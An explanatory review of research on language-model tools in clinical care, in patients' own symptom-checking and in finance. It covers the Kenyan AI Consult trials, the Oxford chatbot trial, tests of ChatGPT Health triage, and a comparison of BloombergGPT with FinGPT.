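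The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it compares more similar groups, but it is still fragile. It is based on only 196 failures, fewer than two per clinician, and the researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the group with the tool but only 29 in the other. They report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than 14 independent results would be, because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

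The researchers estimate that the tool's true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. If the true effect is much smaller, with an odds ratio of 0.77, a trial would need about 40,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting it. This figure uses the researchers' own allowance for similarities among patients of the same clinician.

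### Better notes, similar recoveries

As in the earlier study, clinicians with the tool wrote better notes. When physicians reviewed 2,000 visits from the trial, clinicians with the tool had 74% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and 71% higher odds for the treatment plan. But Agweyu and colleagues found no clear change in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly, started treatment for high blood pressure or referred malnourished children to a nutritionist. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out some improvement.

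Better notes can have little effect on recovery because most patients in primary care get well anyway. Suppose the tool prevents one treatment error in 14 visits, as Korom and colleagues estimated, and one in 20 of those errors would have caused treatment to fail within two weeks. The tool would then prevent between three and four failures per 1,000 patients. The trial could neither detect nor rule out an effect that small, so both studies could be right.

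Patients' recovery also depends on things the clinician doesn't control, such as whether they can afford the medicine and keep taking it. Some benefits take much longer than 14 days to appear. Treating high blood pressure, for example, may prevent a stroke years later.

What patients do after a visit can be a misleading measure of the care they received. In the earlier study, 7.9% of patients sought care elsewhere if their clinician had prescribed inappropriate medicines, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicines they expect. A tool that reduces needless antibiotics could therefore improve care and still lead more patients to try another clinic.

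The trial's design may also have hidden some of the tool's benefit. Clinicians with and without the tool worked in the same buildings and could share what they learned. The trial also began four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have used the tool for weeks. During that rollout, the share of visits in which the first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which Korom and colleagues interpret as learning. If that learning lasted, it would have narrowed the difference the trial could measure.

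GPT-4o was cheap to run, at about 4 US cents per patient, though this excludes the software, training and support around it. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool.

### Reviewers who had met the patient

A study in Nigeria gives a more direct reason to doubt judgements based on notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 community health workers at two clinics in the city of Kano. For each of 660 patients, a health worker wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A clinic physician then examined and treated the same patient. Afterwards, the physician rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

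The health workers changed the prescription for 54% of patients in response to the feedback, and for 95% they said the model had helped them provide better care. The physicians saw little improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a needed medicine but included more tests of little use.

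Laboratory results were similar. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests for patients who did not have malaria, but more needless tests for urinary infections and anaemia. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

Academic physicians also rated the plans for 59 patients from the written records. They judged the revised plan less harmful more often than the original, by 25 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same patients slightly favoured the original plans, but that margin could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups of raters is more than two standard errors, so it is probably real. It may not apply to ordinary patients, because the researchers chose cases in which the clinic's physician saw a serious potential loss of health or a large change between the plans.

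Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model prompted the health workers to plan more care. The academic physicians, who had more training and may have been better at judging long-term risks, valued this extra care more highly. The clinic physicians had met the patients and may have known that some would not keep up a more demanding treatment. The study cannot determine who was right, but it shows that physicians who read the record can rate a plan much higher than physicians who have seen the patient.

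The results do not transfer directly to Penda. The health workers in Kano had less medical responsibility than clinical officers, and they said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician.

### Harms too rare to measure

The Kenyan trial was too small to show whether AI Consult changes the risk of death. During the trial, 27 patients were admitted to hospital and six died, and independent reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. Together, these events affected 0.3% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 0.4% of the others. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but its confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94. The tool might therefore have done anything from cutting hospital admissions and deaths by more than two-thirds to almost doubling them.

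Six deaths among 9,691 patients is about one in 1,600. At that rate, a trial would need more than 75,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of deaths, and more still because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. Simulations based on the first results suggested that more than 100,000 patients would be needed to detect modest differences in rare events, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial. They describe the tool as safe in their abstract, but in their discussion they warn that finding no difference does not show that the two groups were equally safe.

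### Good advice ignored and bad advice followed

AI Consult can fail if a clinician ignores a correct warning or accepts a wrong one. To study these decisions, Agweyu and colleagues had physicians review 1,000 red alerts from the trial. The physicians rated the model's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40 and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42.

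Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers considered 716 of these 1,000 decisions unjustified, and at most 42 of those involved bad advice. Since clinicians followed the advice fully only 195 times, at least 521 of the unjustified decisions were to ignore it or follow only part of it. Clinicians at Penda therefore rejected all or part of good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice.

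Some of those clinicians may have had good reasons they did not write down. One told Korom and colleagues that the tool kept flagging injections even after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. But ignoring an alert can be dangerous. During the earlier rollout, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had issued red alerts recommending oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because the display was unreliable at the time.

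Many of the same researchers had found signs of the opposite problem in the first, button-operated version of AI Consult. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had doctors review 1,469 visits from 2024. The model's response contained a hallucination in 3.4% of them. In one visit, it interpreted "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. In another, it treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

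The reviewers judged 115 responses (7.8%) potentially harmful. In 67 of those cases (58%), the clinician's final notes included at least some of the harmful advice. By contrast, clinicians acted on only 22% of the advice that could have reduced a risk to the patient. Follow-up reviews found no patient who had come to harm.

Bad advice was often easier to follow than good advice, so these percentages don't show that clinicians preferred bad advice. When the researchers checked the 37 most serious cases, they found that the model's advice had often agreed with a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could follow that advice by changing nothing, whereas following helpful advice usually meant revising the plan. Advice that agreed with a mistake may still have done damage by making the clinician less likely to reconsider.

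The Pakistani trial described earlier, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gives clearer evidence of automation bias because researchers planted errors in the suggestions some doctors received. Those doctors chose the right diagnosis in 76% of cases, compared with 91% for the others. The adjusted difference was 18 percentage points. Only half of their cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the rest, the errors lowered accuracy by about 37 points in the cases where they appeared.

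Less experienced staff may be more easily misled by wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a mammogram experiment in which wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists from 80% to 20%, a steeper fall than among their most experienced colleagues. The suggestions came from a simulated product, not a language model, and the first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. If written advice has a similar effect, the clinicians who most need a tool like AI Consult will find it hardest to notice its mistakes.

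### Whether the doctor or the model goes first

One possible safeguard is to have doctors form their own opinion before they see the model's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested this with 70 US doctors and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work with a clinician. One group saw the model's analysis before answering each written case. The other group answered first, using ordinary references, then saw the model's analysis and could revise their answers. In both groups, the model could compare its reasoning with the doctor's and point out where they disagreed.

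Doctors scored 75% with ordinary references alone, 82% when they used the model for a second opinion and 85% when they saw its analysis first. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the study had only enough doctors to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. Doctors using the model did not score higher than the model alone, which scored 87% in the main results and 90% in the abstract, apparently because one figure is a mean and the other a median.

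These results do not show that seeing the model's answer first is safer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes another experiment, in which physicians deferred to a model more when they saw its recommendation before making their own judgement. Deference lowers scores when the model is wrong and raises them when it is usually right, as it was in Everett and colleagues' cases. Even there, doctors' scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell after they saw the model's advice in about 8% of the cases where it gave a second opinion.

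The doctors' answers also influenced the model, and a second opinion that follows the first is less likely to catch a mistake. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and checked whether the model's list of possible diagnoses included all three of the doctor's initial ones. The researchers had told the model to disregard the doctor's answer, but its list still included all three in 48% of cases when it had received that answer, compared with 3% when it had not.

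AI Consult may have the same weakness, because it always works from the clinician's notes and often from a diagnosis the clinician has already entered. A developer could have the model analyse the symptoms and test results before it receives the clinician's diagnosis, and show the analysis only after the clinician has recorded one. This would reduce the influence that the clinician and the model have on each other. The model would still depend on the clinician to ask the right questions and write down the answers.

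## Patients asking a chatbot: the Oxford trial and triage tests

A clinician who uses AI Consult can reject its advice, but many people ask a chatbot about their symptoms with no professional involved. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by KFF, a US health policy organisation, in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot for health information at least once a month. OpenAI counts more than 40 million people a day asking ChatGPT about health, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), though some of them want help with a medical bill or an insurance claim. By July 2026, the figure was hundreds of millions a week, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026).

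Patients who ask a chatbot have to describe the problem themselves and decide what to do with the reply. Bean and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, ran a randomised trial to test how well this works.

### The trial

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten invented scenarios, which described a patient's symptoms, medical history and daily life, including irrelevant details. They then answered two questions: which health service they needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and which medical conditions had led them to that choice.

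Three doctors had agreed on the right service for each scenario. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. A participant got credit for naming at least one condition on the combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, one running on GPT-4o, one on Llama 3 and one on Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models.

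| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Participants using these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were worse at naming a condition than people without one. The control group succeeded more than 40% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, and its odds of success were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups were about equally good at choosing a service. Participants across all four groups chose the right one 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

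When the models worked alone, they also chose the right service only 56.3% of the time on average. Better communication could have helped participants recognise the illness, but many would still have received the wrong advice about where to go.

### Where the information was lost

The chatbots named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, on average about 26 percentage points less often than the same models did when given the full scenario. The participants' final answers named one less often still, by roughly another 34 points. In the analysis of this trial described earlier, Raman and colleagues attributed a similar loss of 30 points to what people did with the answers.

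One conversation shows how a detail can be left out at the start. The scenario described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke that causes bleeding around the brain. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that a participant told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room, fluids and painkillers. A real patient who followed that advice might have died.

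The participant had left out how the headache began. Another participant with the same scenario wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever. GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room, because the symptoms could mean meningitis or bleeding in the brain.

The first conversation went wrong partly because of the model. Both messages mentioned the stiff neck and the sensitivity to light, which are warning signs in anyone with a severe headache. A doctor would have asked when the pain started, but GPT-4o did not. Two conversations are not enough to tell exactly how much the wording mattered, since a model may also give different answers to identical messages.

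In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined closely, the participant's first message lacked necessary information. Participants mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person given the gallstones scenario reported severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion.

Participants also struggled to pick out the useful part of a reply. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than choosing from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Some participants gave weight to the wrong signals, such as one who explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Some replies were also wrong for the reader, including one that told a participant in this British study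 to call Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number.

Doctors reduce the first kind of loss by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors could reach the final diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's history in 66 cases.

### Why simulated patients did not reveal the problem

Developers often test medical chatbots on simulated patients, which is much cheaper than recruiting real people. To see whether such a test would have predicted the trial's results, Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o as the participant in 300 conversations. Each time, GPT-4o received a scenario, asked one of the three chatbots for help and answered the same two questions.

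The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than people did, and chose the right service 57.3% of the time, somewhat more often than people did. Their choices also varied little within each combination of chatbot and scenario. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right service or all ten chose a wrong one.

The simulation also could not be used to identify which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on the choice of service in one scenario than in another, real participants scored only two or three points higher. The researchers found no relationship between the two groups' scores for naming conditions.

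The set-up may explain this, because the same model played every patient with the whole scenario in its prompt. It was instructed to act as someone without medical knowledge, but that could not remove what it had learned in training. It probably kept mentioning the details that matter and recognised the best suggestion. Real participants forgot things, chose their own words and sometimes ignored good advice. This is a reason for caution about AMIE's results with simulated patients, although its developers used human actors in their main tests.

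Scores on exam questions were no better a guide to how well participants would do. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the participants who used that model succeeded in the matching scenario.

### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI has since built a product for people with health questions. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced it on 7 January as a separate space within ChatGPT, designed with advice from physicians. Users can connect their medical records and data from apps such as Apple Health, so the chatbot can take past test results into account and help them track changes. Access was limited at first, but OpenAI began offering the feature to users across the US on 23 July, according to its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

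In this report, ChatGPT Health counts as a specialised system because it adds personal data and protections to a general model. Medical records may supply facts that a user would forget to mention, such as an old diagnosis or a current prescription, but the user still has to report that a headache started suddenly an hour ago.

Within days of the January launch, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested the product's advice on triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and where (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had played down or exaggerated the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting to a doctor. This produced 960 questions,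 each to be answered with one of four levels of urgency.

Three physicians had set the right level in advance. In half of the cases they considered only one level correct, and ChatGPT Health did worst at the two ends of the scale:

| Correct advice | Answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
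| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 33 of the 64 emergency cases (51.6%), recommending that the patient see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It overestimated the urgency of 83 of the 128 minor complaints (64.8%), mostly by suggesting a routine appointment, but sent none of those patients to an emergency department.

The figure for emergencies comes from only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one version, the patient had used an inhaler four times without relief and had a slightly raised carbon dioxide level. ChatGPT Health identified this as an early sign of poor breathing but gave it too little weight because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

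The researchers also tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and it never rated their urgency too low in 128 answers. Including these answers lowers the error rate from 52% to 17%. Neither rate measures how often the product would miss an emergency among its users, because that depends on which emergencies they have.

ChatGPT Health overestimated the urgency of 95% of minor complaints when it had only the symptoms, but of only 34% when the question also included findings such as a negative throat swab. Such findings did not help with emergencies. Connected records might bring a similar benefit for minor complaints if they contain a recent test, but someone with a new sore throat is unlikely to have one.

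False reassurance and false alarm had a smaller effect on the chatbot's recommendations than the published odds ratio of 11.7 suggests. In cases where the physicians accepted either of two triage levels, adding a remark such as a friend saying it was nothing serious raised the share of recommendations that changed from 3.3% to 13.3%. Nearly all of these changes stayed within the range the physicians accepted.

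More troubling were ChatGPT Health's answers about a patient who had suicidal thoughts and a method in mind. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers when the question contained only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also contained normal blood results, even though the danger to the patient was the same.

### The dispute over the test

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is meant to hold a conversation in which patients answer follow-up questions, whereas the researchers sent one message and required one answer. The researchers instructed the chatbot to choose a triage level even if it would normally ask for more information.

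Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, checked how much the format mattered. They put the original cases to six newer general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used either the original wording or a version in a patient's own words, and asked for either a letter from A to D or an ordinary written reply. Two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted the written replies into letters. On the same asthma and ketoacidosis cases, the share rated too low varied widely:

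| Wording of the question | Letter | Written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's own words | 21% | 50% |

Much of the apparent failure in written replies came from converting them into letters. For the patient with ketoacidosis symptoms but no test results, the models typically advised checking blood sugar and ketones immediately, seeing a doctor the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The graders scored only the main recommendation, so they counted some of these replies as "within 24–48 hours". A physician judged 20 of 23 sampled replies safe and doubted that the asthma patient needed to go to an emergency department.

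The answer format can also shift results in the opposite direction. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 written replies but in none of the 25 replies where it had to answer with only a letter.

Given these results, the 52% figure is a poor estimate of how ChatGPT Health performs in use. The results do not show that the product is safe, since Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it in their region. About 60% of all the written replies also left part of the decision to the patient, by making urgent care depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and the Oxford participants often failed to act on the right part of an answer.

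### Newer models, invented patients and people without a doctor

OpenAI has retired the version of GPT-4o used in the Oxford trial, and a spokesperson quoted by The Star said its current models answer health questions far better. Any improvement would matter most for choosing a health service, which the models in the trial often got wrong even when given the full facts. They named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, so more medical knowledge would have done little to help identify conditions, but better conversations might help. OpenAI says current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

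More recent triage results are mixed. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three newer models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 rated the urgency too low in 4.7% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. For high-risk cases, the rates rose to 8%, 16% and 22%. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, found that a general model repeatedly underrated warning signs in Japanese cases, even with settings that made its answers more consistent. Both studies tested models without human users, so they cannot show whether people now benefit more from asking a chatbot. Bean and colleagues think better models might widen the gap between what a model can do alone and what people achieve with it.

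Using invented scenarios also limits the trial. Ethan Goh of Stanford University pointed out that people may talk differently about their own health. Someone in pain can describe it from experience and has a strong reason to get the answer right, but may also be frightened or confused. The comparison between groups is still fair because the control group worked from the same scenarios, but success rates could be higher or lower in real life.

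Many people also turn to a chatbot because they cannot easily see a doctor, so it makes little sense to compare chatbots only with doctors. The Oxford trial compared chatbot users with a control group that had no doctor either. The control group did at least as well using a search engine or a health website. But they were English speakers with free access to the NHS site, and most of the scenarios involved common conditions. A chatbot might help more in a country or language with no comparable website, though a patient there may also have nobody to correct a bad answer.

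## BloombergGPT and FinGPT: two ways to build a financial model

BloombergGPT and FinGPT are language models for finance released within months of each other in 2023. Bloomberg, a company that sells financial data and news, trained BloombergGPT from scratch on a collection that was about half financial text. FinGPT came from the AI4Finance Foundation, a non-profit group that publishes free financial software. Its developers took general models that anyone can download and trained them a little further on financial news and posts. Both groups assumed that a model needs financial training to do well on financial text, but the performance of GPT-4, a general model released the same year, soon cast doubt on that assumption.

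### Building BloombergGPT

A general model can misread financial news because the same event may mean something different to an investor. A plan to cut 10,000 jobs sounds like bad news, but it may raise the company's share price. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023), in *BloombergGPT*, give this example and describe how they trained a model with 50 billion parameters. The text they collected for it came to 709 billion tokens:

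| Source | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages about finance | 298 billion | 42.0% |
| News from other publishers | 38 billion | 5.3% |
| Company filings | 14 billion | 2.0% |
| Press releases | 9 billion | 1.2% |
| Bloomberg's own news and analysis | 5 billion | 0.7% |
| General web pages, books, code, research papers and Wikipedia | 345 billion | 48.7% |

The financial half of BloombergGPT's training data contained 363 billion tokens from documents dated March 2007 to July 2022. Bloomberg's own writing made up less than 1% of the training data, so the company's main advantage was probably its long practice in choosing, cleaning and dating other people's documents. Bloomberg included the general half so that the model could still handle ordinary tasks.

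Bloomberg's researchers had a budget of 1.3 million hours of computing time on A100 GPU chips. Under published rules for matching a model's size to its training text, that budget suited a model with about 50 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The researchers had much less text than that, and if they had added more general text, financial text would have made up less than half of the total. They kept the model at 50 billion parameters and reserved about 30% of the budget for failed runs.

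The researchers started with random parameters and adjusted all 50 billion of them after about every 4 million tokens. They split numbers in the text into single digits, hoping the model would handle them better. The final run used 512 GPUs for about 53 days. They stopped it after 569 billion tokens because the model's predictions on text it had not seen were no longer improving.

### BloombergGPT's results

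Wu and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with three open general-purpose models, GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM. BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 out of 100 on five public financial tests, while BLOOM, the best of the others, averaged 54.4. BloombergGPT led on four of the tests and came a close second on the fifth, identifying names of people, places and organisations.

The gap was much wider on Bloomberg's in-house tests. One involved classifying news stories by whether they would raise, lower or not affect long-term investor confidence in a company. BloombergGPT scored 79.6 and the best of the other models scored 21.0. Random guessing among three labels would score at least 33 on this measure, so something other than misjudging the news must have contributed to the other models' low scores. The prompt contained five worked examples and a question about sentiment, but no explanation of the labels. BloombergGPT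 may have worked better with this format, and its training data probably included many of the same stories, without their labels. Its lead was only one point on social media posts.

In another in-house test, models had to give the stock market symbols of the companies in a text, such as AAPL for Apple, which required identifying the company each name referred to. BloombergGPT averaged 64.8, against 58.8 for the next best model. It did slightly worse than BLOOM, a model more than three times its size, when the task was only to pick out the names.

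Bloomberg built BloombergGPT for its own work, such as translating plain-English requests into the query language its customers use to retrieve data. It released neither the model nor its training data, so outsiders can compare other models only with the scores Bloomberg published.

### FinGPT's data pipeline

*FinGPT* (Yang, Liu and Wang, 2023) argues that finance changes too quickly for a model that costs millions of dollars to retrain. It proposes collecting fresh text automatically and using it to adapt existing models, as often as every week.

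*Data-centric FinGPT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the software that collects the text. It draws on 34 sources, including Yahoo and Reuters for news, Reddit and Weibo for investors' posts, and the US regulator's database for company filings. Users can request a range of dates or the latest pages. The software strips out web links, odd symbols and extra spaces, then discards duplicates and documents that are too short, too long, repetitive or in the wrong language. It saves each company's news one day at a time, so that a failed download does not mean starting again.

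The developers then fine-tune a general model on the result. They have used several, including Meta's Llama 2 and the Chinese model ChatGLM2.

### Low-rank adaptation

FinGPT is cheap to train because of a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a language model's parameters are in matrices, which are large grids of numbers. The model multiplies its internal representation of the text by one matrix after another. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in these matrices, whereas LoRA leaves them unchanged and trains a small correction to some of them.

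The saving comes from the way LoRA stores the correction. A grid of four rows and four columns has 16 entries. If each row and each column is given one number, and each entry is the product of its row and column numbers, eight numbers determine all 16 entries. Such a grid cannot hold every possible pattern, but it can hold a useful range of them. Adding several such grids together allows more complicated patterns, and the number of grids is called the rank.

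A typical matrix in a model of this size has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns:

4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers.

At rank 8, the correction needs eight numbers for each row and eight for each column:

(8 × 4,096) + (8 × 4,096) = 65,536 numbers.

LoRA therefore trains one number for every 256 in the original matrix. If *W* is the original matrix, *B* holds the row numbers, *A* holds the column numbers and *x* is the input, the model now calculates

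*Wx* + *s* × *BAx*,

where *s* is a fixed scale. Liu and colleagues used rank 8 and a setting that makes *s* equal to 2.

In one FinGPT model, LoRA cut the number of trained parameters from 6.17 billion to 3.67 million, according to Yang and colleagues. Training therefore needs much less memory, because the software stores extra data for each parameter it adjusts. The correction is also a small file that users can share or swap for one made for a different task. Med-PaLM's prompt tuning saved computing in a similar way, but it trained extra vectors in front of the prompt without changing the calculations inside the model.

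### Using share prices as labels

FinGPT's developers proposed using share prices to label news for fine-tuning, because paying experts to label fresh news every week would be slow and expensive. Their software labelled a news item positive if the company's share price rose by more than 2% afterwards, negative if it fell by more than 2%, and neutral otherwise.

Such labels cost almost nothing, but they are noisy because news is only one of many things that move a price. If a company reports higher profits on a day when the whole market drops and its shares lose 3%, the software would label the report negative. It would do the same if the shares fell because investors had expected even higher profits. If two stories about the company appear on the same day, one encouraging and one worrying, both get the same label. Subtracting the market's average movement would help with the first problem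 but not the other two.

Investors' reactions to similar news also change over time. Liu and colleagues note that before 2022, investors welcomed reports of Facebook's plans for a virtual world, the metaverse. In 2022, similar reports led them to sell, because higher interest rates had made distant profits worth less. A model trained on the earlier reactions would have wrongly classified the 2022 reports as good news.

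The developers tried the method on 582,734 news items about companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. They trained a Llama model on items up to 1 November 2021 and tested it on later ones. Accuracy rose from 45.0% to 48.1% overall, and from 6.3% to 18.8% on items labelled positive or negative based on the market's reaction, which matter most to traders. Guessing at random between positive and negative would have been right about half the time on those items, so the model must have been labelling most of them neutral.

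### FinGPT-Forecaster

The project released FinGPT-Forecaster, a demonstration tool that predicts share prices, in November 2023. A user enters a company's stock market symbol, a date and the number of past weeks of news to include, and can add the company's latest basic financial figures. The tool collects this material into a prompt. A version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA, then writes an analysis of the company and predicts how its share price will move the following week.

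The developers trained the Forecaster on data about the 30 large US companies in the Dow Jones index, so it may do worse on small or foreign ones. On the project's main page, the AI4Finance Foundation publishes accuracy scores for its sentiment models but none for the Forecaster. A fluent analysis can make a prediction look better supported than it is. Finding out whether such forecasts earn money would also require trading tests.

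### Sentiment scores

FinGPT's best results are in sentiment analysis, the task of labelling a text as good, bad or neutral news for investors. For these models the developers mostly used labels written by people. They tested them on four datasets:

- Financial PhraseBank (FPB) has about 5,000 sentences from news about companies listed in Helsinki, each labelled by five to eight people who know finance.
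- FiQA-SA has headlines and short posts, with a separate judgement for each company or topic mentioned.
- TFNS has 11,932 tweets about finance.
- NWGI has about 20,000 news items that ChatGPT labelled, so a high score means agreement with ChatGPT.

The scores below are F1 scores, which combine how often the model is right when it gives a text a label with how many of the texts that should have that label it finds. A perfect score is 100.

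| Dataset | Llama 2 (7B) | FinGPT from Llama 2 (7B) | FinGPT from Llama 2 (13B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPB | 39.0 | 85.0 | 88.2 | 83.3 |
| FiQA-SA | 80.0 | 86.0 | 87.4 | 63.0 |
| TFNS | 29.6 | 89.4 | 90.3 | 80.8 |
| NWGI | 50.3 | 63.6 | 64.3 | not tested |

Fine-tuning more than doubled Llama 2's score on two of the datasets. The model probably learned how the people who made each dataset use the three labels, for example how good the news must be to count as positive rather than neutral. A few hours of training could hardly have taught it that much finance. Such training is useful to a firm that wants its own labels applied consistently, but it gives FinGPT an advantage over GPT-4, which had none.

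GPT-4's score of 63.0 on FiQA-SA also looks too low. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 87.2 on the same task without examples and 88.1 with five, level with the best FinGPT model. The two groups used different prompts and slightly different test questions, and the 24-point gap shows how much such choices can affect a comparison.

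### What the $262 bought

FinGPT's developers often contrast the millions of dollars it took to train BloombergGPT with the less than $300 it takes to adapt a model. Liu and colleagues worked out both figures from the price of renting GPUs from Amazon in July 2023, about $4.10 an hour for each:

- BloombergGPT: 512 GPUs × 53 days × 24 hours × $4.10 ≈ $2.67 million.
- One FinGPT experiment: 8 GPUs × 8 hours × $4.10 ≈ $262.

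The arithmetic is right, but the two sums covered different things. Bloomberg's covered pretraining a model from scratch, while FinGPT's $262 covered one round of fine-tuning on a model that someone else had already pretrained. Liu and colleagues used the same method to estimate that pretraining Llama cost $4.23 million. A fair estimate of the cost of a Llama-based FinGPT would include that sum, though FinGPT's developers did not have to pay it.

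Neither figure covers staff, data collection or failed attempts. Yang and colleagues had earlier put BloombergGPT's training at 1.3 million GPU hours, which was Bloomberg's entire computing budget and about twice what the final run used.

For someone who wants a sentiment model today, the relevant cost is still that of adapting an existing model, which can be less than $262. The foundation estimates that adapting the 13-billion-parameter model in the table took 17 hours on a single RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card, and cost about $17. A more compressed version of a smaller model cost about $4 but scored 77.7 on FPB, seven to eight points below the uncompressed version.

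### GPT-4 against the financial models

Bloomberg had compared its model with general models from 2022. Li and colleagues, at Queen's University in Canada and the bank J.P. Morgan, repeated the public tests with GPT-4 a few months later. They also listed the best results from small models trained for one task only:

| Test | Best of Bloomberg's three rivals | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Model trained for the task |
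|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (FPB) | 50.3 | 51.1 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment (FiQA-SA) | 53.1 | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Headlines about gold | 79.4 | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Picking out names | 61.0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Questions about accounts (ConvFinQA) | 36.3 | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

GPT-4, which had no special training in finance, beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tests. Its lead was widest on FPB, at about 35 points, and almost as wide on ConvFinQA, a set of conversations where each question requires a calculation from a company's accounts. BloombergGPT did better only at picking out names, which was tested on just 98 examples.

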